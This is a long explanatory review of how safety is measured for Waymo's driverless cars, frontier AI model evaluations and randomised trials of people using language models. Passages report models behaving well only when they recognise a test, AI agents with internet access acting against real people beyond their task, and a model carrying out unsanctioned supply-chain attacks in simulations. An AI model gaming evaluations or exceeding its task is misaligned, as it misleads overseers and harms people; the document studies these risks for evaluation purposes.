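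At the same rate, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would produce about six. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately and says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. Its category for serious injury or death contains about three crashes. Even if all three were fatal, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time.

### The choice of human benchmark

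Waymo and IIHS agree that Waymo's cars crash less, but their figures for human drivers are far apart.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's cars | Humans, according to Waymo | Humans, according to IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 |

In San Francisco, Waymo's crash rate for human drivers is more than five times IIHS's. The correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap, because it raises the police figures by nearly half. Geography probably explains much of the rest, since IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's figure reflects the dense districts where its taxis drive most.

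If we compare Waymo's own injury rates with IIHS's figures for human drivers, the reductions shrink to between 47% and 63%, depending on the city. This comparison is biased against Waymo because it counts every injury alleged after a Waymo crash but only the human crashes reported to police. Waymo's cars still have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on this benchmark, but the reduction in San Francisco is smaller than the 90% Waymo reports.

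Unreported human crashes are a weaker objection to Waymo's airbag figures, which show an 82% reduction without any correction for them. Waymo does correct its overall figure for injury crashes, and without that correction the reduction would be about 74%.

Roads and weather also affect the comparison. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Waymo replies that it compares its cars with people driving in the same places, and that neither group drives in much snow. It concedes that it can't adjust for the time of day, because the public data on human mileage are annual averages. Crashes are more frequent late at night, so without this adjustment Waymo could look worse if its taxis do a larger share of their driving then than people do. The results provide no evidence about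 snowy cities, and little about freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a comparison.

Driverless taxis are often empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Teoh and colleagues found that nobody was inside the taxi in 31 of the 64 crashes. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo responds that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The similar reduction in crashes that set off airbags supports this response. Teoh and colleagues add that having fewer people at risk may be a real benefit to the public, unless robotaxis increase traffic.

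Some critics object to comparing driverless cars with the average human driver, because that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls the human standard "way too low". Waymo says comparing its cars with the average shows what happens when they replace the driving people do now. Nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so a crash rate for them is hard to calculate. Insurance records allow a stricter comparison with newer cars, which have better safety equipment. In a study of 25 million miles by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than cars from 2018 to 2021.

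### Whose data?

Waymo has a stake in the result. It supplies the mileage data, writes the first account of each crash and chooses the methods. Waymo argues that the methods passed peer review, and that anyone can download its data and match each crash to a federal report.

The IIHS study is a useful check on the analysis, but it used mileage figures from Waymo and relied on the companies' accounts to decide which crashes counted. Some of its authors had also written guidelines for such studies with Waymo researchers. Jang found that the accounts can mislead. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the driverless car had hit the other party. A language model given the companies' descriptions classified only seven of these crashes that way, even though its instructions were to consider only the points of contact.

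Teoh and colleagues want the government to require reports of monthly mileage by location and standard descriptions of damage. They consider their own method of reading every report unsustainable as fleets grow.

### Software that changes during the study

Unlike a drug in a trial, Waymo's software changes regularly, so the company's 271.3 million miles combine many releases, some of which are no longer in use. In October 2025, NHTSA estimated that the fleet drove about two million miles a week. If a faulty release doubled the injury rate and stayed on the road for six weeks, or 12 million miles, it would cause about eight additional injury crashes, but the overall reduction in injury crashes would fall only from 82% to 81%.

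Waymo replies that splitting the data by software release would leave too few crashes in each part to detect a difference. It adds that studies of other safety technology, such as automatic braking, pool different makers' systems, and that recent miles make up most of its total because the fleet has grown fast. Waymo checks the software against its own safety criteria before each release.

The published crash rates show no sign that driverless cars are becoming less safe overall. In the IIHS data, Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, although chance alone would produce a fall at least that large about one time in nine. But an overall rate can stay low even if an update makes the cars worse in one situation.

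### School buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began to stop or slow for these buses and then drive past them.

Waymo traced the fault to a release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the software already had a feature to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, it could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would move on.

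Waymo's monitoring detected the first known school bus violation on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. The regulator learned of the problem from a media report about a single incident, which led it to open an investigation, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). In Austin, cameras on the buses recorded further violations. The school district had documented 19 by late November, according to Topka's *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), an email from NHTSA.

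Waymo updated all the affected cars by 17 November and in December filed a recall covering 3,067 of them. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, so the fault added nothing to its crash rate, however often the cars passed a bus.

The violations continued on 12 January 2026, when a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator, reports that five other vehicles also passed the bus. The failure involved the assistant's mistake as well as software, so a software fix alone might not have prevented it.

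Five other vehicles did the same, but a count of violations isn't enough to tell whether Waymo was worse than human drivers. Researchers would need to know how many times each kind of driver encountered a stopped bus and what share of those encounters ended in a violation. Waymo's sensors could provide this data for its own vehicles, and the cameras on the buses could help provide it for human drivers.

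In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo said it had finished the fix. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). This is weak evidence that the fix worked, because schools closed for the summer during that period and a citation requires someone to report the violation and the police to act on it.

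## Testing frontier models before release

A company deciding whether to release a new frontier model has no record of real use like the millions of miles behind Waymo's crash rates, so it relies largely on tests. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes tests for abilities that could endanger the public, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon or an advanced cyberattack. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published safety policies. Every policy METR had studied by August 2024 used capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for further precautions.

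### From a claim to a release decision

An evaluation starts with a claim, for example that a model can't fix faults in large programs without human help. In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that can help test this claim. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the ability to complete software engineering tasks autonomously as a key part of the "Medium" risk level for autonomy in OpenAI's safety policy.

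Each problem in SWE-bench Verified is based on a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before programmers fixed the bug, and has to write its own fix.

Evaluators then decide how much help to give the model. They can reword the instructions, let the model reason for longer, allow several attempts, or add a scaffold, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. Evaluators call this elicitation. In a safety test, they usually want the model's best performance, because a determined user would try to get it too.

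If evaluators adjust the instructions until the model does well on particular questions, its score on those questions will be too high. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide from an international network of government AI institutes, ranks this among the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and reserving the rest for the final score.

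Software usually scores the answers. For SWE-bench Verified, it runs some tests that failed before the model's fix and should now pass, and others that passed before and should still pass. The model never sees these tests, and its fix must pass all of them. When no program can check an answer, evaluators often use another language model to grade it, and NAAIMES advises them to compare a sample of that model's grades with human ones.

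The evaluators then compare the score with the threshold, but the result can be inconclusive if the test is small. Suppose a company sets its threshold at solving half the problems. It has 100 problems, uses 75 for adjustments and keeps 25 for the final score, and the model solves 11 of the 25 (44%). The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 25% to 63%, so the model's true success rate could be well below or well above the threshold. Reducing the margin of error to five percentage points either way would take about 380 problems in the final set.

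Finally, the company decides whether to release the model, add safeguards or wait. Tests of what the model can do provide only part of the evidence for this decision. The company also needs trials with human participants to find out whether people can do more harm with the model than without it.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was itself an attempt to repair a faulty benchmark. Some problems in the original SWE-bench, released in 2023, were too vague to solve reliably, and some of its tests rejected correct fixes. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three reviewers for each, and kept 500. Developers across the industry then reported their models' scores on those 500.

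Progress had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

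| Result of the audit | Problems | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require one particular way of writing the fix | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other serious faults | 7 | 5.1% |
| No serious fault found | 56 | 40.6% |

In one problem, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", but the description doesn't include that name. A correct fix that gives the function a different name will fail.

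The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full set. A model that solved all the remaining problems and none of these would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. The benchmark was therefore close to saturation, the point at which scores no longer separate the best models. The audit covered only problems that a model had struggled with, so it would mostly have missed the opposite fault, where a problem's tests accept a wrong fix.

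Some models had also seen the answers. GPT-5.2, a later model, solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the problem description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning included both that parameter and the software version that introduced it.

OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem across 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some problems or their official solutions. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini produced the official fix. Researchers call this exposure to test material during training contamination, and it is hard to avoid when developers train models on the same public code that the test draws from.

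Solving 31 more problems raises a score by 6.2 points, slightly more than the whole six-month rise. This doesn't prove that memory caused the rise, because a model may guess what a faulty test requires, and different companies' models may have held the top score at different times. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much of any model's score came from contamination. Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, so nobody can work out a model's real ability from its score alone.

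OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified 18 months after publishing it and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. It found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro too, but less often, and no model reproduced a complete official fix. OpenAI competes with the developers whose scores it was discounting, but it also found contamination in its own model. In *SWE-bench Verified*, the independent research group Epoch AI also labels the test "flawed".

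Evaluators can respond to saturation by writing much harder tests. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, recommend making a new test hard enough that the best models score between 0.1% and 10%, which leaves room to measure progress. But if a test is so hard that every model scores zero, safety evaluators can't tell whether the latest model is close to succeeding.

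### What the tests measure

A new, unseen test can still measure the wrong thing. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only about half came with evidence of construct validity. They also looked at where the weaknesses arise. They selected the benchmarks from 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model screened out most of those, and human reviewers made the final selection.

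Many problems began with definitions. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the papers had a widely accepted definition (0.78 × 0.52). The review gives "harmlessness" as an example of a contested concept. Two developers could both report high harmlessness scores and mean different things by the word.

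Another weakness is that a task may require several abilities at once. About 61% of the benchmarks measured a composite ability, such as acting as an agent, which requires a model to understand the request and produce output in the right form. A low score doesn't show which ability the model lacks, and a higher score may mean only that it has learned to follow the format. Bean and colleagues recommend testing each ability separately where possible.

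The review has limits as evidence about safety testing. One reviewer did the main reading of each paper, and agreement on the 46 papers that were reviewed twice was moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The sample also leaves out tests that companies published without peer review or kept private. Those tests may be better or worse than the academic ones, and private tests of dangerous abilities often matter most to a release decision.

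### Sensitivity to the set-up

Evaluators can run the same questions on the same model and get different scores. El Filali and Bedar write that a model's performance can change substantially when the format of a test differs slightly, even in spacing, from the format the model learned in training. According to NAAIMES, the same model may also have materially different capabilities depending on which company hosts it, for example because a host compresses it to save money.

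About 21% of the benchmarks in the 2025 review required output in a structured format such as JSON, a standard layout for data. A model that knows the answer can lose marks on these benchmarks by getting the format wrong. The 21% figure doesn't measure how many points models lose this way.

The scaffold, the software around a model, can also affect its score. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes results from the British government's AI Security Institute, which tested more than 30 models over two years and found that better scaffolding raised scores on cybersecurity tasks. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its scaffold for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, so a comparison of its scores from before and after that date could mix the effect of a better model with that of a better scaffold.

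The number of attempts can make an even larger difference. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each try, it has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A developer could truthfully report either figure. The 10% figure is more relevant to a customer who needs the model to work reliably, and the 65% figure to a safety team worried about an attacker who can keep trying.

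### Test settings and real settings

Test tasks are usually shorter and tidier than real work, and the people who write them decide in advance what information the model will need. Only 31% of the papers in the 2025 review compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting, so readers of the rest have to judge for themselves how well the results would apply to real work. techUK reports that models in the AI Security Institute's tests still struggled with realistic multi-stage cyberattacks, even as their scores on cybersecurity tasks improved.

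Evaluators can make the setting more realistic, but this can be dangerous. In 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute gave AI agents internet access during a test of their hacking ability, because a real attacker would have it. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a small number of runs, the agents took action against real people, beyond what the task called for. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most of its work after tightening internet access, introducing real-time monitoring and reviewing how it designs the tests.

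The tighter controls may make some results less informative. An agent that fails without open internet access might succeed with it, and an evaluator who can't safely allow that access has to estimate the difference some other way.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because something in the input suggests that it is being tested. Tests could then miss dangerous abilities, the risk that Bengio and colleagues raised, and a model could also behave well in a safety test but differently elsewhere.

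Suppose a model passes all 10,000 safety tests, but recognises 95% of them as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 500 provide evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. By the rule of three, the upper limit on its failure rate is 3/500, or 0.6%, rather than 0.03%. At a million uses a day, that means up to 6,000 failures a day instead of 300.

Nobody can reliably estimate what share of tests a model recognises. Evaluators can count how often a model writes that it may be in a test, and NAAIMES advises them to report these remarks and discuss how they might affect the result. But a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. NAAIMES gives no rate for this and describes measuring it as an open line of research. The count therefore cannot show that results without such remarks are sound. It can also overstate the problem, since a model may remark on a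 test and then behave as it would have anyway.

### Why a failure to find an ability is weaker evidence

Despite these problems, tests are good at showing that a model can do something. If a model fixes a program it can't have seen before, and engineers confirm that the fix works, the model has that ability, even if the rest of the test is poor. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations. Such attacks reach a target through software or services the target depends on. The finding shows that the model can do this without being told to, but not how often it would in ordinary use.

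Evaluators can also repeat tests to track how models' capabilities change. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), models completed fewer than 5% of hour-long software tasks in late 2023 and more than 40% in 2025. When evaluators keep the tasks and scoring the same, a faulty question affects the earlier and later scores alike, so the trend can be more trustworthy than either score. Contamination is an exception, because later models are more likely to have been trained on the questions.

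A model's failure on a test has more possible explanations than a success. The model may lack the ability, but it may also have received poor instructions, had a correct answer marked wrong, refused because of a safeguard, or recognised the test. The SWE-bench audit found serious faults in 59% of the 138 problems that a model had often failed.

The evaluators may also have stopped too soon. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of attempts, evaluators who make 50 attempts will see no successes about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). A user who makes 500 attempts has a better than 99% chance of at least one success. Both figures assume that the attempts are independent, and a success is useful only if the user can tell which attempt worked.

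A negative result can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change. A model that was below a company's threshold may cross it if someone builds a better scaffold after the release. The company would have to repeat the test to find out, and it can't take back a model it has published for anyone to download.

Evaluators can make a negative result more convincing by reading the records of failed attempts to see what went wrong, and by trying the same methods on a model known to have the ability, which is the positive control that Kaur recommends. If the methods bring out the ability in that model but not in the one being tested, poor elicitation is a less likely explanation for the negative result. It is still possible, because instructions that suit one model may not suit another.

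### The official guidance of 2026

More than 100 experts contributed to the international report by Bengio and colleagues, published in February 2026. According to the summary in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, the evaluation gap can arise because test results are inflated or because the test environment differs too much from the real one. The article recommends testing throughout a system's life and adapting tests to different languages and uses.

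By February, members of the network of government institutes had agreed that evaluators should state their purpose in advance, make their methods repeatable and report uncertainty, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They hadn't agreed on whether every test needs an explanation of how the ability being tested could lead to harm, or on how to test a complete product rather than the model inside it.

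In the July guide, NAAIMES advises evaluators to start with small trial runs, keep full records and check whether the model has cheated, for instance by looking up answers online. It is still unclear whether cheaper versions of a test are good enough, and which precautions to put first when money is short. To help set those priorities, France's institute suggests that evaluators first work out which decision the test will inform and what result would change it, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

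The guide covers only automated tests that already exist, mostly of what models can do. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and most of the special problems of testing agents. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it doesn't help evaluators get from a score to a release decision. The advice is sensible and reflects the institutes' experience, but it has the same evidence gap as the toolkits, because NAAIMES presents no measurements showing that evaluators who follow it predict real-world behaviour better than those who don't.

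By October, officials were also questioning whether release is the right moment to test. Britain's AI Security Institute writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The institute wants to work with developers on technical practices that could later inform formal standards, and doesn't intend to impose requirements on them.

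Some people involved in testing had reached a similar view. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the incident arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which evaluates models for developers, wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. A company's staff may use a model for months before its release, and a test at the end of that period is too late to prevent harm the model does during it.

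## Randomised trials of people using language models

A randomised trial compares what people achieve with and without a language model, so it measures what access to the model adds. Tests of the model alone can't measure this, because users may ask the wrong questions, fail to notice a wrong answer or ignore the model, and some would have managed just as well without it.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

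By early 2025, language models were beating specialists on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). It was unclear whether such a model could help a beginner do physical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates.

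The trial ran for eight weeks in summer 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without language models and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters off. Participants attempted five laboratory tasks without human guidance. The staff assessing the results did not know which group had produced them. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was whether a participant completed three core tasks.

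Five of the 76 people without models (6.6%) did so, compared with four of the 77 people with models (5.2%). The rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The models may have helped with parts of the work. On one task, 69% of the model group succeeded, against 55% of the others (P = 0.059), and the model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis of all the tasks together, the researchers estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4 (range 0.74 to 2.62). They added this analysis after finding too few successes for the planned comparison, so it is weaker evidence.

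High test scores may have failed to carry over to the trial partly because of how people used the models. In the model group, 40% never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models also contributed by frequently giving incorrect advice, according to an analysis of the participants' chats described in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, but only another trial could show whether more beginners would succeed with them.

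### Why "no significant difference" does not mean safe

The laboratory trial doesn't rule out that the models gave beginners dangerous help, because its confidence interval is wide. If 6.6% of people succeed without a model, the upper limit of 2.62 corresponds to a success rate of about 17% with one, and the lower limit to less than 2%. The trial is consistent with models seriously hindering people, making no difference or more than doubling the number who succeed.

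The interval is this wide because only nine people completed the core tasks. The researchers had planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 640 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

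To show that a model makes little difference, researchers need to set in advance the largest difference they will accept, like the 20% margin in the Swedish breast-screening trial. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human tutors, who each taught students for an hour between two practice tests for the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam. Its limit was 4.09 percentage points either way. Students with AI tutors improved by 0.58 points less than those with human tutors, and the whole 90% confidence interval (2.18 points less to 1.03 points more) lay within the limit, so the two were equivalent by this standard. If the laboratory trial had set a limit of, say, 1.5 times the normal success rate, it would have failed to show that the model made little difference.

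The trial was more informative about how hard the work is. Nine of the 153 participants succeeded, an overall rate of 6%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 11%. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with good track records, to predict the results before they came out. The median predicted success rate was 12% without models and 27% with them. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. After learning the results, the respondents lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

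### Experienced software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 developers and 246 programming tasks. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. The researchers randomised the tasks rather than the developers, so each developer did some tasks with AI tools and some without.

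| | Time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the trial | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The trial in METR (2025) covered 16 expert developers who knew their code well and used the AI tools of early 2025. AI probably slowed them down, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% more time. Even after doing the work, the developers believed that AI had sped them up, so surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them are weak evidence of the actual saving. METR worried that readers would overgeneralise the result and conclude that AI tools were not useful.

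METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit.

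Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the other five, so it cuts the total from 100 hours to 75, a saving of 25%. If the developer holds back four of the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial covers 60 hours of work, which AI cuts to 55, a measured saving of only 8%.

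Random assignment can't correct for bias in which tasks developers submit, because it happens only after they have chosen them. Some developers also failed to finish tasks that they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others let AI agents work in the background while they did something else, which made it hard to measure how long a task took.

METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or giving every developer the same fixed tasks. It could also have each developer use AI for all tasks or for none. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but recruitment would be even harder and the results less precise.

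### Three trials of AI tutors

Three trials published in 2026 gave students access to an AI tutor and got very different results. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google) reports a trial in Sierra Leone, *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low) reports one in Tennessee schools, and *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) reports one at the University of Maryland. All three express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely students' results are spread. A gain of 0.26 SD moves an average student from the 50th percentile to the 60th, and a loss of 0.37 SD moves the same student to about the 36th.

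| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | University of Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 in junior secondary school | About 2,500 in middle school, behind in maths | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Units randomised | 48 classrooms | 53 grades in 18 schools | 30 instructors |
| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| AI tutor | Gemini | Khanmigo | A tutor based on GPT-4o |
| Comparison | Usual lessons | Usual remedial lessons, often with other software | Same or similar courses without the tutor |
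| Outcome | Independent maths test | Standard maths test | Final course grade |
| Effect | +0.26 SD | +0.06 SD a year | −0.37 SD in sections of the same course |

In Sierra Leone, teachers planned each session, had students work in pairs with Gemini, and then led a class discussion. The 95% confidence interval for the benefit ran from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations, so the true benefit could be negligible or very large. Google was testing its own product, although an outside firm wrote and scored the tests without knowing which students had used Gemini. According to the AEA RCT Registry, the data are not publicly available.

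The Tennessee result was smaller but more precise, with an interval from about −0.01 to 0.13 SD (calculated from the published standard error). Students practised on Khan Academy, a learning website, and could ask its AI tutor, Khanmigo, for help. The median student messaged the tutor in only 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake, and about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a reasoning step. Oreopoulos and Low note that practice on Khan Academy without the AI produces similar gains, so the tutor may have added little.

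In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, the organisation's founder, Khan, chooses to "anchor on" 0.14 SD, the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. In the second year, the effect on everyone assigned to the programme was 0.084 SD. Only 61% of them were still in remedial lessons, and dividing 0.084 by 0.61 gives about 0.14. This assumes that students who had left those lessons no longer benefited from them. The 0.14 SD figure also covers the whole programme, including the practice, so it doesn't isolate the AI's contribution.

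*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the provost at Maryland asked for a trial before offering the tutor to all 40,000 students. Half of the 30 instructors added it to their courses. Grades fell by 0.37 SD in sections of the same course and by 0.29 SD across all courses, though the second figure was not significant at the 5% level. Recorded participation in online course activities fell by 0.90 SD. About 74% of students' requests to the tutor were for information, explanations or solutions, while fewer than 1% were for feedback on their own work. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tutor may have displaced activities that help students learn.

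Course grades measure learning less directly than an independent test does. If some courses counted participation towards the grade, a student who learned as much as others but took part less would have received a lower grade. With only 30 instructors, a few strict markers in one group could also affect the result.

### Why the tutor results differ

The Maryland tutor used an older model than the one in Sierra Leone, but the choice of model may matter less than it seems. Northcutt and colleagues randomly assigned students to 13 different AI tutors in the same set-up. One model, which cost about seven cents a session, produced gains equivalent to those from human tutors. The students were volunteers who spent one hour with a tutor, so the result may not hold over a whole term.

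How teachers use the AI is a more likely explanation. In Sierra Leone, teachers received five to six hours of training and built their lessons around the tutor. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), a trial of 7,200 students, instructors designed their own ways of using AI, and learning improved. AI therefore seems unlikely to harm university students generally. The learning results exclude classes that allowed AI in exams, since those scores would partly reflect what the AI could do.

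The trials also differed in how much students used the tools. In Sierra Leone, 69% of students spent at least the requested 12 hours with Gemini, whereas most Tennessee students rarely used Khanmigo. *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, which reports a smaller experiment by some of the same researchers (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues), suggests that AI help is more useful when the software builds it into the practice and makes students work through their mistakes.

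Comparing frequent users with everyone else would not show how much use affects results. Barshay describes a study of 6,000 students in Arizona in which regular users of an AI maths tutor scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less, but the regular users may have been more motivated.

The measured effect also depends on what the comparison group does. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, and the comparison classrooms there continued with ordinary lessons. In Tennessee, the comparison groups in 14 of the 18 schools used other learning software, which probably left less for the tutor to add.

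Three trials that differ in all these ways can't show which difference explains their different results. Researchers could vary one or two features at a time, for example by randomly assigning both the model and whether a teacher leads the session. Such trials are expensive because detecting whether a teacher's involvement changes the tutor's effect takes about four times as many students as detecting an effect of the same size from the tutor itself.

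### Models that change before the results appear

Developers released four frontier models while the laboratory trial was running, and Hong and colleagues published their results six months after it ended. According to METR, companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Critics can reasonably object that a trial's results will always be about a model that people have stopped using.

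Some findings, however, remain useful after the tested model is outdated. The laboratory trial showed how rarely beginners succeed without AI, which gives a baseline for judging later models. The developer trial showed that people can misjudge whether AI is saving them time, and the Tennessee trial showed that students may ignore a tutor that is one click away. A better model might change how people behave in both cases, but researchers now know to measure it.

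Some findings about a model's effect stay valid longer than others. If beginners succeed with one model, they will probably succeed with a more capable one that has the same safeguards. But a finding that a model didn't help them may not hold for the next release. In education, a more capable model could do more harm if students let it do more of their work.

### Repeated trials and designs that allow upgrades

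METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests that developers run on every model still predict what people can do with its help. This approach works only if a developer can strengthen a model's safeguards after release, so it would not help with models that anyone can download or with risks too severe to tolerate until the next trial.

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, and a team of four spent more than a year on it. Running two such trials a year would cost $3.8 million at the same price. METR expects later trials to take less time, however, and sees finding skilled staff as the bigger obstacle. Four trials of the same size would include 612 people, nearly enough to detect a doubling of the success rate if researchers pooled the results. But at two a year, the four trials would take two years, and each would probably test different models.

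Google argues that schools need timely answers, and its trial took only eight weeks. A trial that short could not show whether the gains lasted or whether enthusiasm for a new tool would fade. Short trials can also miss benefits that take time to develop. In Tennessee, the estimated effect was 0.02 standard deviations in the first year and 0.08 in the second, although chance could explain the difference.

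Another option is a standing platform that recruits people continuously and adds new models as they appear. Northcutt and colleagues did this for two months, randomly assigning each student in the AI group to one of the available tutors. They invited about 70,000 students and analysed results from 2,383, so those who took part may not be typical. Adding a model also requires more participants, or every estimate becomes less precise. Researchers should compare a new model only with others that people were using at the same time, since students who join just before an exam may work harder than those who joined earlier.

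Keeping the same participants from one trial to the next would save on recruitment and show how people adapt to better models. But participants recruited as beginners would no longer be beginners after eight weeks in a laboratory. People who like AI may also be more willing to stay in the panel, or less willing if they have to do half their work without it.

Trials can also let participants switch to a newer model partway through. In Sierra Leone, students used Gemini 2.5 Pro for six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three, because Google wanted to test the product as schools would use it. The result is an average over both models, and the contribution of each is unknown. In the laboratory trial, GPT-5 became available on day 28 of 39, too late to help with much of the work.

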